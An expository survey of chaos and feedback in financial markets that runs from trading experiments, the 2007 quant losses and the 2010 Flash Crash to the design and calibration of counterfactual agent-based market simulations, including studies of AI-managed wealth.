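In *Learning in a Complex World* (Hommes, Huber and colleagues, 2023), groups of seven people forecast prices in an experimental economy for 100 rounds. If everyone had forecast the last price they knew, output would have followed the rule from Tambakis's simplified market, λ·x·(1 − x), which is chaotic when λ is high enough. No group produced chaos. Every market settled on a constant price or alternated between two prices, and at the highest values of λ the groups settled on the constant price. In a second version, where participants chose how much to save, no group settled on the alternating prices, though these would have paid participants more.

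People avoided chaos because they didn't keep using a rule that was producing large errors. This weakens the case for expecting chaos based on models in which traders never change their rule. But people don't always calm a market. Hommes reports that in some crop markets with stronger negative feedback, prices swung widely and irregularly for the whole experiment. Prices averaged close to the equilibrium and showed no autocorrelation, so each price was no help in predicting the next. Participants had learned to remove only the predictable part of the swings.

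### Are real prices chaotic?

Ordinary correlation can miss chaos. The rule x(t+1) = 1 − 2x(t)² produces a series in which successive values have zero correlation, although each one determines the next exactly. The BDS test, named after William Brock, Davis Dechert and José Scheinkman, checks for dependence of any kind.

*Regime Discovery and Intra-Regime Return Dynamics in Global Equity Markets* (2026) gives the formula. The test takes every run of m returns and counts the pairs of runs that stay within a distance r of each other throughout. Call the fraction of such pairs C(m, r). If returns are independent draws from one distribution, this fraction should equal C(1, r) raised to the power m. The test statistic is

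BDS = √M·[C(m, r) − C(1, r)^m]/σ

where M is the number of runs and σ puts the result on a standard scale.

A market without chaos can fail this test. Suppose returns are random, but long calm spells alternate with equally long turbulent ones that are five times as volatile. If r is set so that 80% of pairs of calm returns are within r of each other, so are about 20% of turbulent pairs, 28% of mixed pairs and 39% of all pairs. If returns were independent, 0.39², or 15%, of pairs of two-day runs would match. In fact 21% do, because a calm day is usually followed by another. With enough data, the test would firmly reject independence.

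Rejection is therefore necessary but not sufficient for chaos, as *Using nonlinear stochastic and deterministic (chaotic tools) to test the EMH* (2017) puts it. The usual next step is to fit a model of changing volatility, divide each return by the volatility the model predicts, and run the test again. If the rejection disappears, changing volatility was enough to explain it. Researchers have disagreed about whether the rejection always disappears. Even when it remains, the cause could be a poor volatility model or a change in the market partway through the data.

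*Scaling Law for Large-Scale Pre-Training Using Chaotic Time Series* (2025), a paper on training forecasting models with artificial chaotic data, summarizes the debate over chaos in market prices. Share prices show clear nonlinearity but little robust evidence of simple deterministic chaos. The evidence for currencies is more disputed. One study reported chaotic signals in tick-by-tick prices for 14 currency pairs, and another reported signs of chaos in all 12 pairs it examined, even in daily data.

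The evidence for chaos may be weak because prices are recorded too rarely to reveal it. Small errors grow so much over ten chaotic rounds that someone who saw only every tenth price would find it almost impossible to detect the rule behind them. Traders react many times a day, so chaos is hard to rule out from daily data, and the positive findings in daily currency prices are surprising. Tick data have a different weakness, because prices move in fixed minimum steps and bounce between buyers' and sellers' quotes, and these patterns can look like a hidden rule in tests. Random shocks with changing volatility remain a better description than chaos, at least for share prices.

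### Price moves without news

Traders can cause much of the movement in prices even when prices are not chaotic. In 1989, David Cutler, James Poterba and Lawrence Summers examined the largest one-day moves in US share prices since the 1940s and found that many happened on days without major news. In 2008, Armand Joulin and colleagues compared sudden jumps in individual shares with news feeds and found that news explained neither how often the jumps happened nor how large they were. Volatility also tended to rise after a jump and fall after news, which suggests different causes. They proposed that jumps occur when the orders waiting on one side of the market nearly run out.

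Such studies may miss relevant news. In 2019, Jacob Boudoukh and colleagues used text analysis to pick out news that bore on a company's value. That news accounted for about half of the overnight volatility specific to individual shares, but only about an eighth during trading hours. Some of the remainder comes from sources other than feedback, including traders acting on private information and investors moving money for reasons of their own. These investors' flows could have large effects if the estimates for inelastic markets are right.

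Hawkes processes give a more direct measure of how much market activity is a response to earlier activity. In these models each event, such as a price change, makes further events more likely for a while. The branching ratio, n, is the average number of events that each event triggers directly. If n is 0.7, each outside event leads on average to 1/(1 − 0.7), or about 3.3, events in total, including itself, and 70% of all events are responses to earlier ones.

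The branching ratio n uses the same arithmetic as the feedback gain, but it includes price changes regardless of their direction. A market where every rise triggers a fall could therefore have a high n and a stable price.

In 2012, Vladimir Filimonov and Didier Sornette estimated that n for S&P 500 futures had risen from about 0.3 in 1998 to at least 0.7 from 2007, and they linked the rise to automated trading. In 2013, Stephen Hardiman, Nicolas Bercot and Jean-Philippe Bouchaud used a model in which the influence of each event fades much more slowly, and found that n had been close to 1 throughout 1998–2011. By their estimate, automation had made the responses faster but had not increased their number.

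Filimonov and Sornette replied that an estimate of n near 1 could be an artefact. They simulated events that never triggered one another but whose average rate changed from time to time. The true value of n was zero, but the estimate came out near 1. The method treats a burst of events as a chain of responses even when something outside the market caused it. But a model that assumes influence fades quickly will miss slow responses and underestimate n. In 2019, Spencer Wheatley, Alexander Wehrli and Sornette allowed the outside rate to vary and rejected a value of 1. Price changes do seem to trigger further changes, but the estimates are too sensitive to assumptions to show how near a market is to instability.

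### August 2007

Two well-documented episodes allow a closer look at the mechanisms. In the week of 6 August 2007, many hedge funds that traded US shares by computer suffered extraordinary losses, although the S&P 500 rose on two of the worst days. These funds held some shares and bet against others, so general market moves should have had little effect on them.

Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo reconstructed the events with a simple strategy of the same type, which bought shares that had just lagged the market and sold short those that had just beaten it. The strategy lost 1.16% on Tuesday, 2.83% on Wednesday and 2.86% on Thursday, then gained 5.92% on Friday. They concluded that at least one large fund had probably liquidated its positions quickly, perhaps to meet a margin call. Its trades moved prices against every fund with similar positions, and some of those funds had to sell too. This is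 the leverage feedback described by Thurner and colleagues, spread over hundreds of shares. The evidence is indirect because the funds' trades were secret.

Friday's rebound counts against hysteresis in prices, but a fund's losses could still be permanent. A fund with $4 of shares bought and $4 sold short for every $1 of its own capital would have lost 25% by Thursday evening. If it had kept its positions at the same multiple, Friday's gain would have left it about 7% down. If it had closed them on Thursday night, perhaps because its lenders insisted, it would have stayed 25% down. Two funds with the same strategy could therefore have ended the week with very different wealth, and with different power to move prices later.

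In later work, Khandani and Lo found signs that funds had started to reduce such positions in July and continued until the end of 2007. They also simulated a simple market maker, which lost money that week but made money before and after it. They inferred that market makers had temporarily withdrawn from 8 August. Liquidity seems to have returned fairly soon, whereas funds took months to adjust their positions. Conditions in credit markets also worsened that autumn, so it isn't clear that the August losses caused the continued selling.

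### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

The second episode took minutes. According to the two US regulators that investigated it, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. Its program aimed to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

That rule created a feedback loop between volume and selling. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and soon began reselling them to each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The program responded to the extra volume by selling faster. Meanwhile, buy orders waiting in the futures market shrank to about $58 million, less than 1% of that morning's level. The price fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes.

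At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard paused futures trading for five seconds, and the price then began to recover. The selling program that started the fall continued until about 2:51, so the sale alone does not easily explain both the fall and the recovery. The pattern fits a temporary shortage of buyers, which eased because the pause gave buyers time to enter the market. Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues later found that high-frequency traders had traded in much the same way during the fall as before it, so the crash did not require a change in their behaviour.

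Individual shares traded at stranger prices and took slightly longer to recover. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at a cent and others at $100,000. Most prices were back to normal by about 3 p.m., and the exchanges cancelled these extreme trades. Less extreme trades stood, so an investor who had sold at half price kept the loss. Within weeks, regulators introduced trading pauses for individual shares, which changed how the market would respond to the next disturbance.

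Neither episode can be compared with an otherwise identical market that was left undisturbed, so nobody can say exactly where prices would have been without it. But quick recoveries of this size are strong evidence that the market had not moved to another stable price. They are much weaker evidence about traders' wealth, positions or willingness to trade, as the slow recovery of cryptocurrency order books after October 2025 suggests.

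### What volatility cannot reveal

Regulators often watch volatility, large losses and trading volume. Aldridge, whose tipping model showed how herds can attract riders, proves that such measures cannot always distinguish a market that amplifies price moves from one that resists them. In the simplest version,

next return = β × (direction of the last return) + news

where the direction is +1 after a rise and −1 after a fall. A positive β represents herding. A negative β represents traders who bet against each move. If s is the typical size of the news, the model gives the following results for β = s and β = −s.

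| | Herding | Trading against moves |
|---|---|---|
| Volatility | 1.41s | 1.41s |
| Share of periods in which the price falls | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that another fall follows a fall | 84% | 16% |
| Average run of falls | 6.3 periods | 1.2 periods |
| Correlation of successive returns | 0.58 | −0.58 |
| Two-period variance ratio | 1.58 | 0.42 |

In both markets, traders add s to half of the returns and subtract it from the other half, so the returns have the same distribution and differ only in their order. Trading volume is also the same if the two groups of traders are equally large.

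Aldridge calls the runs "stress episodes", but at these settings every fall counts as stress, however small. If only falls larger than s count, the runs average 2.0 and 1.02 periods, a much smaller difference. The equality also requires feedback of the same strength in both markets. Stronger feedback of either kind raises volatility, so volatility gives some information about the feedback's strength, but not its direction.

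Statistics that use the order of returns, such as the last two in the table, can reveal the direction. A simpler test counts how often two successive returns have the same sign. With about 2,700 returns, it can identify the direction with at most a 5% chance of error when feedback is a tenth as strong as the news. Aldridge proves that no test could do this with fewer than about 80. Aldridge calls the result "tight" because the two limits grow at the same rate as feedback weakens, although the first is more than 30 times the second.

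Measuring individual traders' losses can be misleading. A herd-follower that sells half of its maximum holding after each fall is out of the market after two falls, so its own stress can't last any longer. This explains why the herd-followers that Aldridge and colleagues trained on cryptocurrency prices had short periods of stress. In a market where their trades moved the price, the same traders would lengthen everyone else's periods of stress.

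The cryptocurrency prices show no clear net feedback from one hour to the next, since the variance ratios for all three currencies (AAVE, ETC and SUI) were indistinguishable from 1. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026), a study of how exchanges close traders' positions during crashes, also reports no meaningful correlation between successive hourly returns.

In the data of Aldridge and colleagues, large losses still came in clusters. Runs of hours with a loss of more than 2% lasted 1.09 to 1.13 hours on average, compared with 1.02 to 1.04 if such hours had been independent. Volatility explains this without any herding, because large moves in either direction tended to follow large moves. The correlation between the absolute values of successive returns was 0.22 to 0.27. Aldridge's model cannot produce this pattern because it assumes that the scale of the news never changes. Anyone who used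 runs of losses to detect herding would first have to allow for changing volatility.

"No net feedback" is also a weaker finding than "no feedback". Herding and the trades that oppose it may cancel out over an hour, or herding may be strong only on days like 10 October 2025, when the three currencies fell by between 15% and 32% in a single hour. Two years of data also cannot rule out a weak effect that is always present. The variance ratio for ETC was 1.017, but its margin of error runs from about 0.97 to 1.06. If the true value were 1.017, feedback would be about 2% as strong as the news, and the simple sign test would need almost seven years of hourly prices to identify its direction with 95% reliability.

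## Designing counterfactual simulations when price paths diverge

A counterfactual simulation runs one simulated market twice, with and without a change such as a new trading fee, a larger share of trend followers or a single large order. Both runs should start from the same market state and receive the same random events. Real markets don't allow this comparison. For example, nobody can rerun 6 May 2010 without the mutual fund company's sale.

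### Matching the random events

Simulators get their randomness from a pseudorandom number generator, a program that turns a starting number, the seed, into a fixed sequence of random-looking numbers. Modellers usually give both runs the same seed and assume that each event will then get the same random number in both. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) explains why this often fails. Suppose the 500th number decides whether trader A buys and the 501st decides whether trader B does. If a new fee makes trader A draw one extra number, trader B gets the 502nd, and every later event is also shifted by one number.

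Buffalo and colleagues, who work on epidemic models, give the example of a vaccine that has no effect. Checking whether it protected each person still uses up random numbers, so the simulated epidemic takes a different course. Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, warn that this kind of noise can hide small effects and make a purely beneficial vaccine seem to increase disease.

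A partial solution is to use a separate random-number sequence for each class of event, such as news or orders. An extra draw in one class then doesn't affect the other classes, but it can still change which numbers later events in the same class receive. Buffalo and colleagues instead compute each random number from the seed and a label for the event, which in a market might be "trader 17, day 40, decision to buy". The same event then gets the same number in both runs, whatever happened before it.

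Matching matters because it can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. If A and B are the outcomes with and without the change, the average difference over M matched pairs has a variance of

[Var(A) + Var(B) − 2·Cov(A, B)]/M

Suppose each outcome has a standard deviation of 10. If two runs are unrelated, the difference between their outcomes has a variance of 200. If matching the runs gives their outcomes a correlation of 0.9, the variance falls to 20, so a tenth as many runs give the same precision. Klein and colleagues report savings of more than tenfold for some of their disease models.

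### Why one pair of paths misleads

Matching removes accidental differences between runs, but the market may still be sensitive to tiny changes. The rule x(t+1) = 1 − a·x(t)², which is chaotic at a = 1.9, shows the problem without random numbers. Suppose a policy lowers a from 1.9 to 1.85, while a trivial change moves the starting point from 0.300 to 0.301.

| Version | x after 11 rounds | Distance from original |
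|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.372 | |
| Trivial change | 0.618 | 0.990 |
| Policy | −0.688 | 0.316 |

The trivial change moved the path three times as far as the policy did. After the first few rounds, x cannot fall below 1 − a, so the policy reliably raises the lowest possible value from −0.90 to −0.85. In round 11, however, x happens to be lower with the policy than without it, so this comparison gives the wrong sign for the policy's effect.

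### Placebos and ensembles

The first safeguard is a placebo, a change that should not matter. One placebo is to draw an extra random number and not use it. If the results differ from the original, the random events in the two runs no longer match. Identical results are reassuring but, as Buffalo and colleagues note, do not prove that the events will stay matched under every other change. A second placebo is to make a real but trivial change, such as buying one extra share in the first minute, to see how far paths separate when nothing important has changed.

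The next step is to run the original, the placebo and the policy versions many times. Each set contains one run of each version, all with the same random events, and each new set uses new events. The runs of one version form an ensemble. *Persona-Trained Monte Carlo* (Ishbulatov, 2026) proposes using an ensemble of simulated markets to estimate crash probabilities and the size of the largest falls, though nobody has yet built the system. The proposed ensemble would randomly vary the mix of traders, their individual choices and, optionally, outside shocks. Varying only the shocks would understate the uncertainty if the mix of traders was also unknown.

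Researchers can then compare how often crashes happen, how deep they are and how long prices take to recover. They should define a crash before seeing the results, so that they can't pick whichever definition favours the policy. In a hypothetical example, a researcher tests a trading fee by simulating 1,000 sets of three five-year markets, and counts a fall of at least 20% within a month as a crash. No market crashes more than once.

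| | Original | Placebo | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a crash | 80 | 84 | 52 |
| Falls of 20–30% | 56 | 59 | 29 |
| Falls of more than 30% | 24 | 25 | 23 |
| Median fall in a crash | 25% | 25% | 29% |
| Median recovery time | 45 days | 44 days | 58 days |

Suppose that 30 of the sets crash both in the original and with the placebo. The placebo then "prevented" 50 crashes and "caused" 54. If 20 sets crash both in the original and with the fee, the fee prevented 60 crashes and caused 32. The placebo changed the outcome in 104 sets and the fee in 92, so a single pair in which the fee prevented a crash would be almost no evidence that the fee reduces crashes. Over the whole ensemble, however, the placebo's effects nearly cancel, leaving 4 more crashes than in the original, while the fee leaves 28 fewer.

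For matched runs, the standard error of the change in the number of crashes is roughly the square root of the total number of crashes prevented or caused. For the fee, this is √92, or about 9.6, so the reduction of 28 crashes has a 95% range of about 9 to 47. The placebo's increase of 4 has a 95% range from a reduction of 16 to an increase of 24, which is consistent with no effect. With unmatched runs, the standard error for the fee would have been about 11.1. Matching saves only about a quarter of the runs here because most paths separate before they crash.

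Crashes are deeper and recoveries slower on average with the fee, apparently because it prevented mild crashes and hardly changed the number of severe ones. Some runs end before the price has recovered. The researcher should record their recovery times as "longer than" the time observed, since dropping these runs would make recovery look too fast.

### Why rare crashes need many runs

If a market crashes in 1% of runs, a set of ten runs will contain no crash about 90% of the time. Seeing no crash in ten runs rules out only crash rates above about 26%, at the 95% confidence level.

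Comparing two low rates takes far more runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a policy halves the crash rate from 1% to 0.5%, a researcher needs about 4,700 unmatched runs of each version. For a reduction from 0.1% to 0.05%, it takes about 47,000. This is often feasible. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026), a study of AI-managed wealth, simulates a five-year market in about eight seconds on one processor core, so 4,700 runs of each version would take about 21 hours. Retraining the traders for each run could make this impractical.

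### When one long run is enough

A researcher can sometimes replace an ensemble with a single long run and average over time. The market must be stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour does not change over time, and ergodic, meaning that all sufficiently long runs divide their time among the market's states in the same proportions. Kohli assumes both in a proof that uses a time average to estimate how similar the traders' orders are.

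Even then, a long run contains less information than the same number of independent observations. If a price closes 1% of its distance from equilibrium each round, a researcher learns about as much about its average from 10,000 rounds as from 50 independent observations.

Time averages fail when different runs settle into different states. For example, no single run of the order-book model of Steinbacher and colleagues could show both outcomes. The same problem arises in the two-road game when it has two attractors with different average costs. Permanent bankruptcies and learning that never settles can also make the later part of a run unrepresentative of the earlier part.

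To check whether one long run is enough, a researcher can start several from very different states. If their averages differ by more than the fluctuations within each run can explain, the researcher needs to average across runs and also report the separate outcomes. Multiple runs are also necessary for questions about a particular period, such as the first month after a fee begins, because a long-run average would hide the transition.

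### Two tests for memory

One test for hysteresis is to raise a parameter in small steps and then lower it again. For example, a researcher could raise the share of trend followers from 10% to 50% and back, and record volatility and liquidity at each step. Each step must start from the state where the previous one ended, since restarting the market would erase the effects of earlier steps. If liquidity at 30% is lower on the way down than it was on the way up, the market may have hysteresis, or it may just be slow to adjust.

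Repeating the sweep at half the speed, and then at a quarter, helps to distinguish delay from hysteresis. A gap caused only by delay shrinks towards zero as the sweep slows, whereas hysteresis leaves a gap that stops shrinking before it reaches zero. Delay caused part of the gap that Aldridge found for simulated market makers. Random shocks complicate the test because, if the sweep is slow enough, a large shock will eventually push the market from one stable state to the other, and the gap can close even though both states exist. Researchers should therefore report the gap at several speeds.

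Another test for hysteresis applies a temporary shock to one of two identical copies of the market, removes it, and lets both copies continue with the same random events. Chaos alone can keep the two paths apart, so a lasting gap between them is not evidence of hysteresis. The test therefore has to compare many shocked and undisturbed markets to see whether they eventually have the same distribution of prices, volatility, liquidity and wealth. If many shocked markets stay in a different state and those given a placebo do not, the shock has had a lasting effect.

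Varying the size of the shock makes this test more informative, because in a market with several stable states only large enough shocks should have a lasting effect. The matched pairs are still useful, because a shock could permanently move equal numbers of markets in opposite directions, and the two distributions would then look the same.

### Trained agents need a second ensemble

When the traders are trained agents, chance affects both their training and the market afterwards. Suppose the crash rate depends on which policies the agents learned, and typically differs from the average across training runs by 4 percentage points. Testing one set of trained agents in 1,000 simulated markets cannot reduce that uncertainty, because every market contains the same policies.

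Training ten sets and testing each in 100 markets reduces this part of the standard error to 4/√10, or about 1.3 points. Training 100 sets and testing each in ten markets reduces it to 0.4 points with the same number of market runs. Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 training sessions for each setting, which is unusually many. Whether agents should retrain after a policy changes depends on how quickly real traders would adapt.

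### Fast simulators, small ensembles

Computing speed is no longer the main obstacle to large ensembles. *EvoMarket* (Zhong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) simulates an hour of trading in Chinese shares in about 12 seconds while keeping prices close to historical data, so a thousand such runs would take less than three and a half hours. *JaxMARL-HFT* (Mohl, Frey and colleagues, 2025) trains several trading agents at once on a graphics processor, up to 240 times as fast as a comparable program on ordinary processors. So far, researchers have mostly used these simulators for small demonstrations.

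Zhong and colleagues tested a sudden wave of buying and a sudden wave of selling. They compared each with an undisturbed run that used the same seed, repeated the shocked run ten times and plotted the average path. The simulator steers the market towards a target order book, and the ten runs differed because the researchers added random errors to that target after the shock. The spread between runs therefore reflects uncertainty about the target, not differences in news or traders. Because of the steering, the plot also cannot show whether the market would have recovered by itself.

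An average of ten paths would hide a crash in one of them. If one path falls by 20% and the other nine do not move, the average falls by 2%, just as it would if all ten fell by 2%.

In *TradeFM*, Kawawa-Beaudan, Sood and colleagues (2026) also averaged ten runs in their stress test. Their neural network, trained on billions of US share-trading records, generates orders one at a time and takes the resulting price changes as input. For one asset, the researchers added buy or sell orders at ten times the normal frequency. The price rose with the extra buying and fell with the extra selling. An order book would tend to produce this result even if the network did not respond to the extra orders, because purchases use up the cheapest offers first.

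The network takes only the latest 1,024 events as input, which cover about two to five minutes for a heavily traded share. An older shock can affect its orders only through the current price and any orders still waiting to be filled. Kawawa-Beaudan and colleagues produced a larger ensemble of 256 runs to forecast a price, but they say that stress testing still needs validation.

The experiment by Mohl and colleagues is better designed to separate causes. They trained a market maker together with a trader who had to buy or sell 600 shares, using recorded 2024 orders for Amazon shares as the rest of the market. They then tested all four combinations of learned and fixed strategies. The trader paid more when the market maker used its learned strategy than when it used a standard formula. Training several versions of each agent and testing them in every combination would show how much of this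 difference was due to luck in training.

The recorded orders limit what the experiment can show about stability. If the two agents push the price down, the recorded traders neither panic nor look for bargains, so the experiment lacks most of the feedback in a real market. Mohl and colleagues leave it to future work to remove these orders after training and to measure the agents' price impact.

### AI-managed wealth

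Kohli made much more use of matched runs, in a study that simulated 995 markets. A standard market has 3,000 clients who hold 20 US shares and cash through AI agents from a few companies. The agents follow fixed rules, but Kohli based the similarity of their opinions on measurements of real language models. Half of the agents sell when volatility rises above a target, and 30% halve their clients' holdings after a 15% loss from the peak. Outside news comes from reshuffled blocks of real share returns from 1990 to 2022.

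Separate random sequences generate the news, the clients, the agents' opinions and their conversations with clients, so two versions can differ in one policy and keep every other input the same. Kohli's main measure is based on five-day falls caused by the agents' own trades. It is the size of fall that only 1% of five-day periods exceed.

Spreading the clients evenly over ten AI providers changed this measure by 0% (±5 percentage points) in six matched pairs. Combining slower trading, more varied risk settings and a daily trading limit reduced it by 63% (±4 points) in 18 pairs. In this model, market-wide selling therefore comes mainly from risk rules that react together, not from shared opinions. Those rules trigger sales of all shares at once, whereas differences of opinion mostly move money from one share to another.

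These differences are more reliable than the levels. When the agents managed 5% of the market, the main measure averaged 1.41% over three runs in one experiment and 1.95% over four runs in another, although the settings were apparently the same. A five-year run has about 1,260 trading days, so its worst 1% is about 13 overlapping periods, which may all come from one or two sell-offs. Matching helps because both versions go through the same sell-offs.

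None of the policies in this comparison was a placebo, though the change of providers gives a rough idea of how much the measure varies when a policy has little effect. The most serious gap is in the evidence on rare collapses. When Kohli let liquidity fall further in turbulent periods, the price deviation caused by the agents grew without limit in one of three original markets, while all three markets with the combined policy stayed stable. One collapse in three runs is consistent with a true rate from about 1% to 91%, and none in three with any rate up to about 71%. The difference is a good reason to run a larger ensemble, but three runs are too few to estimate how much the policy reduces the risk.

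### A shock that Kohli applied and removed

Kohli also gave the agents a falsely pessimistic view for five days and compared each market with an undisturbed copy. Across four runs per test, the market fell by up to 1.22% on average when the error affected every provider. It fell by 1.05% when the error affected only the largest provider, which served about 80% of clients, and by 0.19% when it affected one of ten equal providers. Using several providers limits the damage from one provider's error, but it did not reduce ordinary market-wide selling.

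This is the design for testing memory, but Kohli used it to measure the largest fall. A permanent effect on prices is unlikely because clients have a limited number of shares to sell and, under the pricing rule, the outstanding order imbalance that moves the price shrinks by 5% a day.

The clients' holdings can have a longer memory. An agent that halves them after a 15% loss restores them only when the loss has narrowed to 7.5%. At a 10% loss, the client may therefore have full or half holdings, depending on whether the loss reached 15% earlier. Lamba's factory has the same kind of memory. A longer test could check whether a brief shock leaves enough accounts at half holdings to change how the market responds to the next shock.

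### Replaying history and forecasting fragility

For the historical comparisons, Kohli replayed the real daily returns of seven periods of market stress and added AI agents that managed up to 10% of the market. At 10%, the agents deepened the 2020 crash by 8.6 percentage points (±1.1) over three runs. In 2008, they made the market's low 1.5 points shallower. They sold early, which brought part of the fall forward, then bought again as volatility eased before the market bottomed.

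All three runs of an episode use the same historical returns, so the margin covers only chance variation in the simulated agents' behaviour. The replay also keeps other investors' behaviour as recorded, however much the agents sell. The result therefore estimates what these agents would add to a fixed crash, not how 2020 would have gone if they had been trading.

Kohli's fragility index is an attempt to forecast such selling from data that a regulator could collect:

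index = 10,000 × Y·σ·√s/(1 − k)

Here Y is the strength of price impact, σ is daily volatility, s is the typical size of swings in the agents' net orders relative to daily trading volume, and k is the estimated feedback gain. Kohli simulated 240 markets with randomly chosen settings, calculated the index from the first half of each and used it to forecast the main measure in the second half. In the 80 markets held out for testing, the index explained 56% of the variation on a logarithmic scale. The agents' share of the market explained 23%, and the concentration of AI providers explained none.

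The index still explained 56% when the feedback gain was left out, so it seems to work by measuring the size of the agents' combined trades. There is no evidence yet that it can detect approaching instability. Kohli expects the gain to matter more when a market is close to instability, but few of the simulated markets may have come that close.

Each of the 240 markets ran only once, so it is unclear how much of the other 44% is luck. Rerunning each one with new random events would separate luck from what the index misses. The exercise also assumes the first half of a run is a good guide to the second. That assumption could fail when a market is close to changing state, which is when a regulator would most need a warning.

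### Simulations that produce booms and crashes

AI coding tools have made simulated markets much easier to build. Byrne Hobart describes one in *What Can You Learn from a Deterministically Chaotic Market Simulation?* (2026), published in his finance newsletter, The Diff. The simulation took 24 hours of intermittent work with OpenAI's Codex, runs a couple of dozen trading strategies and handles about 4,000 trades per second. Its companies issue shares when prices are high and buy them back when prices are low.

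One strategy bought shares in companies that were buying back their own, and bet against companies that were issuing more. It went through cycles of gains and losses as money moved in and out. Hobart can measure exactly how much each trader contributed to this bet, which is impossible in a real market, but says that such a model "isn't proof" of how real markets work. The article doesn't report how many runs there were or compare runs with and without a change. To test whether crowding causes the losses, one could limit the money in this strategy in one set of runs and let it grow freely in another.

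The article's title calls the simulation deterministically chaotic. To check this, Hobart could change one small order, measure how quickly the new history separates from the original, and repeat the test from many starting points.

In *Blind Extrapolation as a Powerful Force in Finance* (2026), Dewey and Haghani simulated decades of trading among simple traders with different beliefs. The simulations produced bubbles, crashes, persistent trends and more volatility than news alone would cause. Dewey and Haghani attribute much of this to extrapolators, who expect recent returns to continue, and acknowledge that including these traders adds volatility directly. They do not report the number of runs.

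To measure the extrapolators' contribution, a researcher could replace them with traders who have the same wealth but fixed expectations, then run the original and modified markets with the same random events. Deleting the extrapolators would also take their money out of the market, so any difference could come from the missing money instead of the missing beliefs.

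## When a simulated result can be trusted for a real market

A large set of matched runs can show that a trading fee reduces crashes in a simulated market, but not that simulated crashes have the same causes as real ones or that real traders would respond to the fee in the same way. The result may also depend on something the model leaves out, or on a technical choice such as the rule that turns orders into prices.

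### Fitting a model to data

Calibration means choosing parameter values that make a model's output resemble real data. Researchers can observe some parameters directly, as Platt (2019), in *A Comparison of Economic Agent-Based Model Calibration Methods*, explains with the example of homeowners' ages. Others, such as how strongly traders react to recent profits, appear in no data set, so researchers have to infer them from their effects. They usually simulate the market with many sets of values and look for the set that minimizes

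f(θ) = distance between simulated and real data

where θ is the list of parameters. In the method of simulated moments, the distance is a weighted sum of squared differences between summary statistics, such as volatility or the correlation of successive returns. Platt's main objection to this method is that the choice of statistics is arbitrary and may miss important behaviour. Bayesian estimation starts with a probability for each set of values and raises the probability of those under which the real data would be likely. It produces a range of plausible values instead of a single best set.

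Platt compared several calibration methods and found that Bayesian estimation consistently did better than methods that minimize a distance, and that it gave reasonable estimates in many cases. But Platt concluded that no method could yet calibrate large models definitively.

Most modellers use a much looser standard. They adjust parameters by hand until the model reproduces "stylised facts", the qualitative features that most markets share. For share prices, these include fat tails (more extreme returns than a normal distribution would produce), clustered volatility, and almost no correlation between successive returns.

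### Why different mechanisms pass the same test

Almost any mechanism that makes volatility change over time will produce fat tails. Suppose daily returns are normally distributed, but long calm spells alternate with equally long turbulent ones that are three times as volatile. Kurtosis, a measure of how common extreme values are, is 3 for a normal distribution. For this mixture, with σ equal to 1 on calm days and 3 on turbulent ones, it is

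3 × (average of σ⁴)/(average of σ²)² = 3 × 41/25 ≈ 4.9

The long spells also cause volatility to cluster. The calculation is the same whether the turbulence comes from bursts of news, from funds at their leverage limits, as in the model of Thurner and colleagues, or from traders switching strategies, as in the Lux–Marchesi model. A regulator needs to know which cause is at work, because changing the leverage limit would do little about bursts of news. Platt argues that because so many models with very different rules reproduce these facts, the facts cannot be used to tell which model is right.

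A simulation may fit every recorded price perfectly and still be wrong about how traders behave. Suppose that in the Brock–Hommes market with contrarians and fundamentalists, research costs $1 and β, the intensity of choice, is 0.5. Near fundamental value, 62% of traders are contrarians, and each gap between price and fundamental value is −0.85 times the last, apart from small random shocks. A second market, where traders never switch rules, follows the same pattern if half of them are contrarians and those contrarians react more strongly (g = −1.87 instead of −1.5). As long as gaps stay small, no statistic calculated from prices can distinguish the two markets.

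If the cost of research rises to $3, the contrarian share in the first market rises to 82%, the multiplier becomes −1.11 and the equilibrium becomes unstable. In the second market, nobody switches and the equilibrium stays stable.

Parameters are identifiable if different values would produce different data. Small price moves cannot identify g and β separately, and more years of similar data would not help. Larger price swings, records of which rule each trader used, or prices from before and after an earlier change in research costs might separate them. Bayesian estimation would at least reveal the problem, because many pairs of g and β would remain about equally plausible.

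### Recovering values that researchers already know

A basic test of a calibration method is to generate data from a model with known parameter values and see whether the method can recover them. This is easier than calibrating to a real market, because the model being fitted is the one that generated the data.

In *Some challenges of calibrating differentiable agent-based models*, Quera-Bofarull, Dyer and colleagues (2023) tested calibration on 100 rounds of prices from a Brock–Hommes market. They had four values to estimate, the trend strength and bias of each of two forecasting rules. Their method calculated exactly how a small change in each value would alter the simulated prices, including indirect effects through all the earlier prices. The fit still improved slowly, and no faster than with a method that did not use this information.

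The first search method worked poorly because noise in the estimated effects grew as the calculation followed them through more rounds. This growth can be severe in an unstable market. For instance, an effect that grows by a factor of 1.9 each round is about 600 times as large after ten rounds. When Quera-Bofarull and colleagues ignored the indirect effects, the calculation became slightly biased but much less noisy, and the calibration succeeded, so the data had contained enough information. A poor fit to real prices may therefore result from a poor search rather than a wrong model.

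In *Machine Learning–Assisted Calibration of Agent-Based Models*, Habtemariam and Lee (2026) tested ways to reduce the computation needed for the search. They trained a surrogate, a fast statistical approximation of the simulator, to predict how well each set of values would fit, and then simulated only the half predicted to fit best. They compared 48 set-ups, 40 with a surrogate and eight without, on the Brock–Hommes model and a model of economic growth called Island. The table compares the best set-up with a surrogate to the best without one.

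| | Brock–Hommes | Island |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in parameter error | 20.0% | 63.8% |
| Reduction in computing time | 32.1% | 61.1% |

The time savings were mostly reliable, but the gains in accuracy were not. No surrogate significantly changed the average error on Island, and the only significant changes on Brock–Hommes were increases in error. Because 40 of the 48 set-ups use a surrogate, the best set-up would use one five times out of six even if surrogates had no effect on accuracy. The best combination of methods also differed between the two models, so success in calibrating one model is weak evidence of success in calibrating another.

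### Traders who adapt to the new rule

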